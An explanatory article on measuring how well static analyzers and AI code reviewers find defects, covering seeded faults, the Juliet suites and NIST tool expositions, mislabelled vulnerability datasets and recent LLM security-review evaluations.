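# Testing automated assessors with seeded faults and known defects

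## What a known-defect test is

A known-defect test measures how reliably an assessor finds defects by giving it material whose defects the tester already knows. The assessor is a tool, AI system or person that examines an artefact, such as a program, a chip design or an AI model, and reports any defects it finds. A defect, which programmers usually call a bug, is an error in the artefact that can make it misbehave under some conditions. Testers either plant defects or collect ones that developers found and repaired earlier, then compare the assessor's reports with the known defects.

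If an engineer plants 50 faults in a working program and an assessor reports 40 of them, the assessor has found 80% of the planted, or seeded, faults. The program almost certainly also contains natural defects, which arose in ordinary development, whether a person or an AI system wrote the code, and nobody has a list of those. Anyone deciding whether to release the program wants to know about the natural defects, and the 80% applies to them only if the assessor finds both kinds at about the same rate.

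*Evaluating Bug Finders* (Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier comparison by Kupsch and Miller between automated tools and an in-depth manual search for vulnerabilities. The tools found the simple implementation bugs but none of the vulnerabilities that took a deep understanding of the code or its design. An engineer who had tested the tools by seeding only simple implementation bugs would have given them a high score without learning that they missed these vulnerabilities.

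### Ground truth and the scores

Scoring an assessor requires ground truth. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this as knowledge of all the weaknesses in a test case, including the location and class of each. Since 2008, NIST has run exercises in which the makers of static analyzers, programs that look for defects in code without running it, try their tools on shared test material.

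With ground truth in hand, a tester can sort the results. A true positive (TP) is a defect that the assessor correctly reported, a false negative (FN) is a defect it missed, and a false positive (FP) is a report about code that has nothing wrong with it. Two scores follow directly:

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of the known defects that the assessor reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. (*Evaluating Bug Finders* calls precision the "true-positive rate", a name that most statisticians give to recall.)

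The third score needs test cases in pairs, a faulty version and a repaired version of the same code. An assessor earns a point for a pair only if it reports the defect in the faulty version and does not report it in the repaired one:

Discrimination rate = pairs that earn a point / total number of defects

Precision is a poor guide on paired material because half of the test cases are faulty, so a tool that flags everything gets 50% precision without examining anything. The table shows the calculation for 50 pairs and some hypothetical assessors.

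| Assessor's behavior | Faulty versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Recall | Precision | Discrimination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each version | about 25 | about 25 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Flags 40 faulty versions, and the repaired versions of 10 of those | 40 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Flags 40 faulty versions, and the repaired versions of the 10 it missed | 40 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

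The last two rows have identical recall and precision, but their discrimination rates differ because that rate depends on which repaired versions the assessor wrongly flagged. The coin-tosser gets a discrimination rate of 25% by guessing, so a low score above zero is not evidence of skill.

Precision on paired material also does not predict precision in use, because most places in real software where a defect could sit are safe. Suppose an assessor flags 80% of faulty places and 20% of safe ones, as in the table's last two rows, and an engineer runs it on a program with 1,000 such places, 10 of them faulty. It will flag 8 faulty places and 198 safe ones. The same assessor's precision drops from 80% on the paired material to just under 4% on the program.

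*Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions*, an article by the NIST team, reports that eight analyzers had similar precision on Juliet, a large suite of synthetic programs, but that their discrimination ranged from 45% to 93%. The denominator for discrimination was presumably the defects that each tool had found. It cannot have been all the defects in the suite, since the tool with 45% found only 2% of the defects of the types it covers. The denominator is the first thing to check when comparing discrimination rates between studies, because the choice can turn a very low score into a respectable one.

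### What a test suite needs

Delaitre and Black's team judge a test suite on three properties. Relevance is how close the test code is to real code. Ground truth is knowing enough about the defects to tell whether a tool found them. Statistical significance requires enough comparable defects to support a conclusion. Testers can easily underrate this last property. If a tool finds 40 of 50 defects, the result is compatible with a true detection rate of about 67% to 89% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it finds 4 of 5, which is also 80%, the range is roughly 38% to 96%. Splitting 50 faults evenly among ten defect types leaves only five per type, so the result for each type is about as imprecise as in the second case.

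No readily available material has all three properties. Production software is relevant by definition, and a large program has many defects, but nobody knows where they all are. Reviewers can estimate a tool's precision by checking a sample of its warnings by hand, as the NIST team did with 879 warnings in its fifth exercise. They cannot count the defects that every tool missed, so they cannot calculate recall.

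Published vulnerabilities are relevant test cases because they come from real code, and they supply ground truth because an analyst can use the public record and the repair to work out where each defect was. However, they are few. Delaitre and colleagues collected 49 from the bug tracker of Wireshark 1.2.0, a large program for analyzing network traffic, and these were spread over several kinds of error. The ground truth is also incomplete, since a published list covers only what somebody found and reported. A warning that matches nothing on the list may be a false alarm or a real defect that nobody has noticed yet, so an analyst cannot calculate precision from the list alone.

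Synthetic test cases are small programs that a generator builds around a chosen defect. They come labeled and in the tens of thousands, so they provide both ground truth and a large sample, and they usually come in pairs. But they are much simpler than the programs people use. In *Evaluating Bug Finders*, the tools' precision was generally higher on synthetic Java programs than on two production programs, and it also differed between the two production programs.

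One way to get all three properties is to plant many faults in production software. The software makes the test relevant, there are enough faults for statistics, and whoever plants them knows where they are. NIST tried this in its sixth exercise. The tools found the injected bugs at a different rate from the bugs that were already in the same software, and the team concluded that the quality of the injected bugs needed to improve.

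### Two uses of fault injection

Reliability engineers also put faults into systems, but they do it to learn whether a system survives them. The shared name, fault injection, causes some confusion. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe it as testing fault-tolerance mechanisms on the faults they exist to handle. In each experiment they inject a fault into a working system and record whether it produces an error, whether the system detects the error, and whether correct service continues. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of coverage, the probability that the mechanism handles a fault correctly. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer (1997), in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, describe ways to inject faults, including probes that alter the current at a chip's pins, heavy-ion radiation, and changes to a program's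 instructions before it loads.

A known-defect test evaluates the assessor, using a faulty program that may never run. A tolerance experiment tests how a running system handles faults, so a fault that suits one can be useless for the other. Radiation that flips a bit in memory is a fair test of error correction, but it leaves the source code unchanged, so a code reviewer has nothing to find. A missing check that matters for one input in a million is a good test of a reviewer, but it would probably lie dormant in a tolerance experiment. Arlat's team exclude such runs when they measure coverage against errors.

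Mutation testing is a test of an assessor because it checks whether a set of test cases can detect small changes to a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, with one change in each. In a doctoral thesis on software fault injection, Natella distinguishes mutation testing from fault injection by their goals. Mutation testing evaluates and improves test cases during development, while fault injection examines how a finished system handles the kinds of faults that escape development, and so needs realistic faults much more. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that a mutant useful for testing need not represent the faults left in production software.

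Natella measured how often injected faults fall short of that standard. He planted more than 76,000 faults, of types taken from records of real failures, in two database systems, MySQL and PostgreSQL, and in RTEMS, an operating system for embedded devices. He then ran 50 of each project's own test cases against every fault and treated a fault as unrepresentative if more than half of the tests caught it. He reasoned that developers would have found and fixed such a fault long before release. About 15% of the faults in MySQL were unrepresentative, 23% in PostgreSQL and 72% in RTEMS. Natella was studying fault tolerance, but the same problem affects tests of automated assessors. An assessor that reviews code after testing will seldom encounter faults that are so easy to catch, so a suite full of them would measure the wrong skill.

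### Origins

Seeding began as a way to test people. Around 1970 Gerald Weinberg proposed hiding known errors in programs to train and evaluate the programmers who had to find them. He borrowed the idea from radar stations, which mixed artificial aircraft with real ones to keep operators alert and measure their performance. In 1972 Harlan Mills turned seeding into a statistical method, with a formula that estimates the number of original errors from the share of seeded ones that testing uncovers. An early survey of testing methods by the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, noted that the formula depends on seeded and original errors having the same statistical properties.

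Richard Lipton suggested mutation in a student paper in 1971 and published the method with DeMillo and Sayward in 1978. It rests on the premises that competent programmers write programs that are almost correct, and that test data good enough to expose small faults will also expose subtler ones. The Bureau's survey pointed out that neither premise can be proved and that both need evidence from a wide variety of programs.

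Most of the hardware experiments came later, in the 1980s and early 1990s. For example, Hsueh and colleagues describe a Swedish system that placed a two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber, exposed one processor to radiation and used the other as a reference to detect flipped bits.

### When AI systems write and review the code

These methods were developed for code written by people. The premise about competent programmers refers to humans, and NIST's criteria for injected bugs include reflecting a human programmer's coding style. AI systems now write and review code too, which makes the test's assumptions about both the code's author and its reviewer less secure.

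An AI system may make different mistakes from a person, or the same mistakes in different proportions. If so, a suite that mirrors human defects perfectly could still be a bad sample of the defects an assessor will meet in AI-generated code. Records of repairs to human-written code cannot show whether the two populations differ, or by how much, so this needs to be measured.

The makers of a conventional static analyzer can tune its rules to a public test suite. A language model poses a further problem because its training data may include the suite itself, along with the vulnerability notices and repairs. Some of its 40 correct reports out of 50 could then come from memory, which would not help it find unpublished defects.

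A review is also better evidence when the reviewer is independent of the author. Delaitre and colleagues compare agreement between tools to fire detection, where a smoke detector and a temperature sensor together give better evidence than either alone because they work differently. A model that reviews its own code, or code from a closely related model, is much less independent. If the author model misread a specification, the reviewer may misread it in the same way. Faults seeded by an outsider will not reveal this weakness, because they don't come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares. An assessor could find 40 of 50 seeded faults and still miss the defects that a related author model produces most often.

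## The Juliet suites and the NIST tool expositions

Juliet is a public suite of tens of thousands of small C, C++ and Java programs with known defects. The Center for Assured Software, part of the US National Security Agency (NSA), developed it and first released it in December 2010. Each program demonstrates one defect type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list that the MITRE Corporation maintains. For instance, CWE-78 is OS command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run commands they choose.

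NIST distributes Juliet through a repository that also holds test programs from companies, universities and other agencies, some as large as production software. *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)* (Black, 2025) reports that the repository contains more than 450,000 buggy programs in five languages, covering over 150 classes of weakness.

### How a test case works

A Juliet case has one "bad" function with an intended defect, and one or more "good" functions that do similar work without it. Some good functions pass safe data to the same risky operation, while others accept the unsafe data but handle it properly. A case therefore works like the faulty and repaired pairs used to calculate the discrimination rate.

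Black (2018), in *Juliet 1.3 Test Suite*, prints the central lines of a case about measuring text. C's usual function for finding the length of a string, strlen, counts bytes until it meets a zero. A "wide" string spends several bytes on each character, and for ordinary English letters all but one of those bytes are zero. Suppose the string is ten letters long and the program runs on a typical Linux PC, where a wide character takes four bytes. The bad function then goes wrong as follows:

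1. It calls strlen on the wide string. The count stops after the first byte, so the answer is 1 instead of 10.
2. It reserves memory for that many characters plus one for the end marker, which comes to two characters, or 8 bytes.
3. It copies the whole string, 11 characters with the end marker, into the reserved block. That is 44 bytes, and the last 36 overwrite whatever lies next to the block in memory.

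This is a heap-based buffer overflow, CWE-122. The fix measures the string with wcslen, which counts wide characters, so that the block is big enough. To catch the defect, an analyzer has to work out that the copy is longer than the space reserved for it, not just spot a suspicious function name.

The suite repeats each defect in numbered flow variants, which put the same faulty lines in different surroundings. Variant 03 wraps them in "if (5 == 5)", so the analyzer must recognize that the condition is always true. Variant 53 passes the data through four files. A tool that reports the plain version but misses variant 53 can recognize the defect but probably cannot follow data from file to file.

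However, Juliet has fewer distinct mistakes than test cases, because many cases are variants of the same mistake. When NIST noticed that the suite had no integer overflows caused by adding one with C's "++" operator, it substituted the operator into the existing addition cases. Together with the matching cases for subtraction, this produced four sets of 684 C cases each, and each set repeats essentially one mistake. An analyzer that does not model the operator could miss all 684 cases in a set. A confidence interval that treats them as 684 independent defects will be much too narrow.

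### Size and coverage

| Version | Release | Test cases | Defect types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2010 | 59,125 (45,324 C/C++ and 13,801 Java) | 116 for C/C++, 106 for Java |
| 1.1 | 2011 | 81,056 | 181 over both parts |
| 1.2 | May 2013 | 86,864 | a dozen added, others withdrawn |
| 1.3 | October 2017 | 92,985 (64,099 C/C++ and 28,886 Java) | over 100 |

The figures come from Black's account of version 1.3, except for the count of 181 types, which comes from Boland and Black's *The Juliet 1.1 C/C++ and Java Test Suite*.

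For version 1.2, the NSA center withdrew seven defect types from the C/C++ part and eight from the Java part because it had decided that their test cases were invalid. They included "missing critical step in authentication", covert channels, and reliance on cookies without checking them. Some of these seem hard to demonstrate in a page or two of code. Whether a login procedure lacks a step depends on what the designers required, and a small program comes with no requirements. "Missing required cryptographic step" stayed in, presumably because the programming interface determines the steps. The bad function leaves out a call to CryptHashData, and anyone who knows the interface can see that the call is missing.

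Juliet therefore leans toward mistakes that are visible in the code itself, which static analyzers are best at finding. In a comparison of four ways to look for vulnerabilities in electronic health record systems, static analysis found the most implementation errors, while systematic manual penetration testing, in which people attack the running system, found the most design errors. A high score on Juliet is little evidence that a tool can find design errors.

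### How tools scored on Juliet

The NSA center ran nine tools on about 60,000 synthetic cases covering 177 defect types. It kept the tools anonymous and did not publish figures for individual tools. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi, in *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities*, relay the main result from an NSA presentation: 21% of the vulnerabilities in the C/C++ cases and 27% of those in the Java cases were not detected by any tool. Open-source tools found some of the defects but were not among the best in any class.

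In their own experiment, they ran three widely used commercial analyzers on the largest part of Juliet that all three supposedly covered, which was 21,265 C/C++ cases of 22 defect types and 7,516 Java cases of 19 types. They counted a tool as detecting a type if it correctly flagged at least one bad function of that type.

| Language | Types no tool detected | Types one or two tools detected | Types all three detected |
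|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | 6 of 22 | 7 of 22 | 9 of 22 |
| Java | 2 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 4 of 19 |

The paper's abstract describes the 6 of 22 as "27% of C/C++ vulnerabilities", but this is a percentage of vulnerability types. It is not comparable with the NSA's 27%, which is a share of Java vulnerabilities. Six types is still a bad result, given that the bar was one correct report and the tools' makers had claimed to cover all 22. The suite may have caused some of the failures, since the experiment came before NIST's 2017 repairs.

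Recall was near or below 50% for every tool, whether the researchers averaged over defect types or pooled all the cases. They call this comparable to random guessing or worse, which is too harsh on recall alone, since a coin-tosser flags half of the good functions too. The paper has a better measure in its G-score, the harmonic mean of recall and the share of good functions that the tool leaves alone:

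G = 2 × recall × (1 − false-alarm rate) / (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate)

Flagging functions by coin toss gives a G-score of 50%. A tool with the same 50% recall that flags only 10% of the good functions gets 64%. There was no statistically significant difference between the three tools on this score. One tool had a lower false-alarm rate than the others on C/C++, but on Java the rates did not differ significantly.

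Díaz and Bermejo had earlier tested nine tools on a much smaller set from SARD. Recall ranged from 52.8% to 76.9%, and false-alarm rates from 6.5% to 63%. Those figures exclude defect types that a tool was not designed to find, and the recall test had only 78 cases for 21 types, fewer than four per type on average. The spread in false-alarm rates still matters, because false alarms do more than waste time. In a study of four Ericsson products, developers recognized only 37.5% of a tool's false alarms as false, and a developer who believes a false alarm may change code that was already correct.

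### The expositions from 2008 to SATE V

Meanwhile NIST was running the Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE), a series of exercises for toolmakers. The test material changed as each round revealed what the previous one could not measure.

The 2008 exposition used open-source programs with no list of defects, so the researchers could estimate precision but not recall. In 2009 they added the findings of security experts who had reviewed some of the programs by hand. The researchers could then check which of these findings the tools had missed, though the list was only as complete as the experts' review.

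In 2010 NIST began choosing programs based on their entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of vulnerabilities. This made recall measurable, but only for a handful of vulnerabilities in each program.

*Report on the Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) IV* (Okun, Delaitre and Black, 2013) describes how the fourth round addressed the shortage by adding Juliet 1.0, which contained tens of thousands of weaknesses described precisely enough for a program to score the results. The organizers also improved their procedure for locating each CVE entry in the code, and gave every team a virtual machine, a simulated computer with the test programs already set up. The setup matters because the C standard leaves many details to the compiler, so an analyzer with the wrong settings is in effect examining a different program.

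In its first attempt to score Juliet results, NIST sorted five tools' reports into thirteen groups of defect types. It concluded that both the groups and the procedure for matching warnings to test cases needed improvement.

SATE V kept synthetic cases, production software and published vulnerabilities, so the NIST team could compare them. Precision is the only score available for both Juliet and production code, and it was generally higher on the synthetic Java programs. Recall is compared between Juliet and the published vulnerabilities, which are so few that only a large difference between the two scores is meaningful.

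The gap is to be expected because Juliet cases are small. *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (Black, 2019) gives the length of a typical C case as about 200 lines, in one to six files. An analyzer can examine every path through a program that small, but it has to take shortcuts on a million lines. Juliet recall is therefore best treated as a rough ceiling on the tool's recall for the same defect types in real code.

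Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi report similar results on Juliet and on three open-source programs with known vulnerabilities. This is some support for using the suite, because it shows that tools with mediocre scores on Juliet also miss real vulnerabilities. But the programs had so few known vulnerabilities that the researchers inspected the output by hand. It would take many more real defects to show that a tool that outperforms another on Juliet also does so on real programs.

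### Mistakes in the test cases

All these scores depend on the functions being correctly labeled good or bad, and thousands in Juliet 1.2 were not. The string-measuring case above is one of them. In the older version, its bad function copied only as many bytes as it had reserved, so nothing overflowed. An analyzer that traced the memory correctly would have found no overflow and lost a point, while a cruder tool that flagged any use of strlen on a wide string could have earned it.

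The largest group in Black's list of corrections was the 5,200 C cases under CWE-78 that contained no command injection on Unix systems, about 8% of the C/C++ suite. Other cases contained defects that nobody had intended. In 576 cases, the code meant to guard against overflow did so incorrectly, and 144 cases read past the end of a constant string on 64-bit machines. A tool that reported one of these defects would have been right but might have been marked as raising a false alarm. The corrections changed 21,552 files.

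Version 1.3 still has known faults. Hundreds of cases use memory after freeing it, and thousands have small memory leaks. Many good functions fix the defect by replacing the dangerous input with a fixed, harmless value. Programmers seldom repair defects this way, and it makes the good version easy to tell from the bad one.

### Analyzers that claim never to be wrong

Most analyzers use rules of thumb and make mistakes. A sound analyzer works from a mathematical model of the program, and its makers claim that its findings are always correct. Since no algorithm can decide every question about every program, a sound analyzer may return "unknown" or warn about code that turns out to be safe, but it must not report faulty code as safe.

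Recall and precision are a poor way to test such a claim, because a tool that is right 99% of the time has already broken it. For SATE V, NIST introduced a separate test, the Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria, named after the philosopher William of Ockham. The version for SATE VI has three requirements:

1. The tool's makers claim that it is sound.
2. The tool produces findings for at least 75% of the sites, the places in the code where a defect of the given kind could occur.
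3. No finding is incorrect. A single one disqualifies the tool.

The second requirement excludes a tool that is never wrong because it rarely gives a definite answer. NIST had set that threshold lower in SATE V.

Two analyzers, Astrée and Frama-C with the Eva plug-in, went through the full check in SATE VI. NIST staff ran them with help from the makers. According to Black's slides, the check covered 19,142 buggy sites from 40 of Juliet's CWE groups; NIST sorted these sites into 15 classes and extracted 46,651 warnings to compare with them. Black and Walia (2020) conclude in *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* that both tools satisfied the criteria.

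The comparison also exposed thousands of mistakes in Juliet 1.3's manifest, the file that lists where its known errors are, and several systematic mistakes in the test code. NIST had already revised the suite two years earlier. If "thousands" means only 2,000, that is still one mistake for every 19 of the suite's 38,802 C cases. A flawless assessor, graded by a script against the manifest, could therefore score several points below 100%, and a buyer could not use a difference of two or three points to choose between tools.

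This result is somewhat circular. The list was supposed to judge the analyzers, but where a tool disagreed with it, NIST decided that the list was wrong. That is legitimate if someone has read the code, which NIST's researchers are well placed to do, but it makes the verdict depend on their judgment as well as on the suite. The procedure also corrects only the mistakes in the list that one of the two tools contradicted. Anyone who grades a very capable assessor, including an AI system, will have the same problem, because the assessor loses marks wherever it is right and the answer key is wrong. The remedy is to have people review the disagreements before counting them as errors, which takes time that automatic scoring was meant to save.

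Frama-C's *SATE VI Workshop* (2019) mentions that tools and answer lists did not always define a defect's location in the same way. The line that causes a failure can differ from the line where it appears, so a tool and an answer list can disagree without either being wrong. NIST planned to correct the manifests and add more information to its test cases, including proof that the defect is real and the expected behavior when it is triggered.

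### What the suites are good for

In its reports on the expositions, NIST warns readers not to use the analysis to rate or choose tools, and its *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) VI* page describes the exercise as a non-competitive study. The warning seems right, because toolmakers run their own analyzers and know the settings better than most customers will. The result also depends heavily on the mix of defect types. A tool built to find memory errors will look better on a suite full of them, regardless of how common they are in the customer's code.

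NSA's *CAS Static Analysis Tool Study Overview* states a more modest purpose for the center's own tests, which is to identify where each tool is strong and how to combine the tools. The study leaves out cost, speed and ease of use. The experiment with three commercial tools supports combining them, since 13 of the 19 Java defect types were detected by only one or two of the tools. Another comparison, on industrial programs at Ericsson, found that the analyzers Coverity and Klocwork reported largely separate sets of vulnerabilities.

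In his slides, Black also recommends Juliet as "useful to calibrate tools". He means that an engineer who wants to catch a certain kind of bug can run the analyzer on Juliet's cases of that kind, adjust the options until it reports them, and learn what its warnings look like. This shows that the tool can report such bugs with those settings, but not what share of them it will find in the company's own software.

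Juliet's file names contain the CWE number and the name of the defect, and labels such as "bad" and "goodG2B" mark the defective and non-defective code. A conventional static analyzer ignores these names and labels, but a language model can read the answer from them. They are easy to remove, but removing them does not help if the model was trained on the suite.

Juliet 1.3 appears to be the latest release. In 2019 NIST was developing version 2.0, with cases in C#, JavaScript and Python, but there is no sign that it came out. In October 2023 NIST published version 3 of a program that generates vulnerability test suites. SARD now marks one form of the 1.3 suite, *Juliet C/C++ 1.3 with extra support*, as deprecated and unsuitable for new work, so it is worth checking which copy you download.

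SATE VI, which added injected bugs to production software, held its workshop in September 2019, and its main report followed in June 2023. Workshop participants expected a SATE VII that would take results in SARIF, a common file format for analyzer output, but that exposition does not seem to have taken place.

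## Taking real defects from repair records

When developers repair a defect, their version-control system keeps the code from before and after the repair. The earlier version contains the defect and the later one should not, so the two resemble a pair of Juliet functions but come from software that people use. iBugs, an early collection of such pairs, supplied snapshots of the program from right before and right after each fix.

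A before-and-after test uses these pairs to measure the discrimination rate. It assumes that the repair removed the defect and that the tester knows which changes relate to the defect. Both assumptions are wrong fairly often.

### Bugs with tests: Defects4J

*Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) gave researchers a set of real bugs because many experiments used mutants or hand-planted faults instead. The first version had 357 bugs from five Java programs, and the collection has since grown to 854 from 17 projects. Each bug must have an entry in the project's issue tracker, a fix in a single commit (a saved set of changes) and a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. The maintainers also remove unrelated changes from each fix by hand.

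*An Anatomy of 488 Faults from Defects4J* (2025) notes that several fixes still include unrelated refactoring, which rearranges code without changing what it does, and that some entries contain more than one independent fault. If an assessor reports only one of two faults in an entry, the tester has to decide whether that counts as a success.

The tests can also be unreliable. Krafczyk and Schmid (2026), in *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard*, ran the tests for 835 of the bugs together, one at a time, and on busier or quieter machines. They found problems with 180 bugs (21.6%), such as tests whose results changed between runs. For another 59, deleting a single statement made every test pass, although the developers' own fix had done more than delete code. This is a serious problem for automatic repair tools, which treat a passing test as success, but it matters less for an assessor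 that only reads the code.

### Vulnerabilities from public records

Scripts do most of the labeling in the large collections of vulnerabilities. A script usually follows a CVE entry to the commit that fixed the vulnerability, then labels every function the commit changed as vulnerable before the fix and safe after it. BigVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul work this way. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) merged these three with a fourth collection and applied stricter rules. The result, PrimeVul, has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 labeled benign.

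The recipe mislabels healthy code when a fix also changes it. For example, the fix for CVE-2019-11922, a vulnerability in the compression library zstd, changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. The commit only added debugging messages to three of them. Zhang and Chen (*VulValidate*, 2026) triggered the defect, which writes a byte past the end of a memory buffer, and traced it to the fourth function. Against these labels, an assessor that reported only that function would get 25% recall on this commit, while one that flagged all four would get 100%.

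*DiverseVul* (2023) sorts the label errors into three kinds. In the first, the vulnerability is spread over several functions, so no single one contains it. In the second, a healthy function had to change to fit the repair, for instance because it calls the repaired function. In the third, the change has nothing to do with the vulnerability, which was true of 17.4% to 50% of the functions checked in four collections. Errors can also arise earlier, because the recipe can pick a commit that does not fix a vulnerability (*Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, 2024).

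Several teams have measured how many "vulnerable" labels are right. Ding and colleagues and the DiverseVul team checked small samples by hand, and the table includes their results. Zhang and Chen had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, rebuild the old programs and try to trigger a defect in each of the 35,849 functions labeled vulnerable in three collections. This cost about $60,000 in total.

| Collection | Labels correct, by hand check | Confirmed by running the code | Rejected | Undecided or not run |
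|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| PrimeVul | 86% or 92%, depending on the rule | 92.2% | 1.4% | 6.3% |

The two methods give different results for BigVul partly because they use different criteria for a wrong label. The DiverseVul team marked a label as wrong if a reader could not recognize the vulnerability from that function alone. Zhang and Chen accepted a label if the function contained any real defect, even if it was not the one in the CVE entry. They also judged 581 of the agent's cases without seeing its answers, and agreed with at least 90% of its confirmations and 92% of its rejections in every collection.

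Errors on this scale make scores hard to interpret. If about half of the "vulnerable" labels in CVEfixes are wrong, a perfect assessor would get only about 50% recall. Detectors trained on wrong labels can also learn to reproduce them. LineVul, a detector trained on BigVul, had 91% precision against the original labels but 47% against Zhang and Chen's corrected test set, which also leaves out undecided cases. It had apparently learned, in part, which functions security commits tend to change.

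Ordinary bug-fixing commits also mix the fix with other changes. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, had four people label each changed line in 3,498 commits from Java projects. They estimate that 17% to 32% of the changes fix the bug. Much of the rest is tests and documentation, which a tester can easily leave out, but even in production code only 66% to 87% of the changes fix the bug.

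PrimeVul's stricter rules remove most of the noise. It accepts a function as vulnerable if the commit changed no other function, if the official description of the vulnerability names the function, or if the description names the function's file and the commit changed nothing else in that file. These rules exclude many vulnerabilities whose repair involved several functions, and those may well be harder to find.

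A repair record doesn't always show which line the assessor should point to. Some fixes only add code, such as a missing check, so the faulty version has no deleted or altered line to mark as the defect. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) report in *Beyond the Diff* that this was true of 32.6% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions in their collection, VulSpot. In these cases, they mark the existing statement that the new code protects.

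### How far to trust the repaired version

The "safe" labels have weaker support than the "vulnerable" ones. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) explains that "safe" labels have no source of ground truth and usually mean only that nobody has reported a vulnerability. In VulSpot's C and C++ pairs, about 9% of the repaired versions later needed another security fix. An assessor can therefore lose points for correctly reporting a vulnerability in code labelled "safe", as it can on Juliet.

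Pairs are still worth using because they reveal assessors that flag nearly everything. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) showed language models the two versions in each of 1,000 function pairs separately. GPT-5.2 called both versions vulnerable in 82% of the pairs and got 11% of the pairs right. Grok 4.3 did best of the seven commercial and large open models, with 25%.

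Grok 4.3's 25% matches the coin-tosser's score, but a coin-tosser would also get 25% of pairs backwards, clearing the faulty version and flagging the repaired one, while Grok did this in only 4%. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the percentage of reversed pairs from the percentage of correct ones, so any guesser scores about zero. Grok 4.3 scores 22 points, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 and GPT-5.2 scores 9. The models notice some repairs, but in most pairs they give both versions the same answer.

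Part of the reason is probably that the models saw each function without the rest of the program. Zhang and Chen cite an earlier manual check in which Risse and colleagues found 104 functions that really were vulnerable and judged that none could be recognized as vulnerable from its own text. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well an assessor does when it can open other files.

### The Airbnb study

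In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (November 2026), Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested AI assessors on defects from their own company, Airbnb, and gave the assessors access to the surrounding code. Public defect collections lack mistakes specific to one company, such as misuse of an in-house access-control library. Models are also less likely to have memorized the answers when the records are private.

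The defects came from outsiders' reports to Airbnb's public bug bounty program, penetration tests by outside firms, and the company's own engineers. Each defect had a ticket. The researchers kept only tickets that were linked to the pull request that fixed the defect (a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before it joins the main code) and whose fix changed application code. They built two tasks from these tickets.

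1. The assessor reviews the pull request that introduced the defect. An AI tool proposed the likely culprit from the project's history, and one of the authors checked it. They left out defects that took several pull requests to create, for example when one adds faulty code and another switches it on. This left 40 cases.
2. The assessor searches the repository as it stood just before the fix. Nobody has to find the culprit, so an AI judge could do the checking: it had to find the ticket's defect in the version before the fix and not in the version after. This gave 49 cases.

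The assessor could read files, list folders and search file names, but it never saw the ticket. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on the assessor's findings would have largely fixed the known defect. The table gives the share of defects found, with 95% confidence intervals, before and after one round of prompt tuning.

| Model | Pull requests, original prompt | Pull requests, tuned prompt | Repository states, original prompt | Repository states, tuned prompt |
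|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (38–67%) | 57.5% (42–72%) | 61.2% (47–74%) | 67.3% (53–79%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20–48%) | 30.0% (18–45%) | 71.4% (58–82%) | 69.4% (56–81%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (9–32%) | 17.5% (9–32%) | 36.7% (25–51%) | 44.9% (32–59%) |

GPT-5.5 leads on the first task and Sonnet 4.6 on the second. With the original prompts, the differences have p-values of 0.07 and 0.29, so neither lead is secure. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri consider only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on the first task established.

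They attribute the change in ranking to what each task rewards. The first prompt told the assessor to report only problems that the pull request introduced, and to leave out doubtful ones. A model does well on this task if it can work out a definite attack from a small oddity. In one case GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 noticed the same odd code. Sonnet called it unconventional, while GPT-5.5 worked out that anyone could use it to trigger a privileged operation without logging in. Opus 4.7 opened no files at all in 12 of the 40 cases.

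The second prompt required a thorough audit, which suited Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet made about 46 file reads and searches per case, compared with 24 for GPT-5.5. It also reliably recognized an unsafe way of loading YAML, a common data format. GPT-5.5 missed this defect three times after reading the file that contained it.

This account is plausible, but the prompts changed along with the tasks, and nobody tried the audit prompt on the pull requests. The judge may also have affected the results. On the first task, it returned "unknown" for seven of Sonnet's cases and one of GPT-5.5's, and these counted as failures. If they had all counted as successes, the gap between the models would have shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5.

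The second task may also be easier than it sounds. The assessor started from a list of modified files, and if these were the files the fix changed, the list already gave the rough location of the defect.

### Tuning on the test cases

To tune the prompt, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri gave another AI model the assessor's working records for the defects it had missed and the tickets describing those defects. The model proposed changes to the prompt, and the researchers tested the new prompt on the same defects. They held out no cases for a final test.

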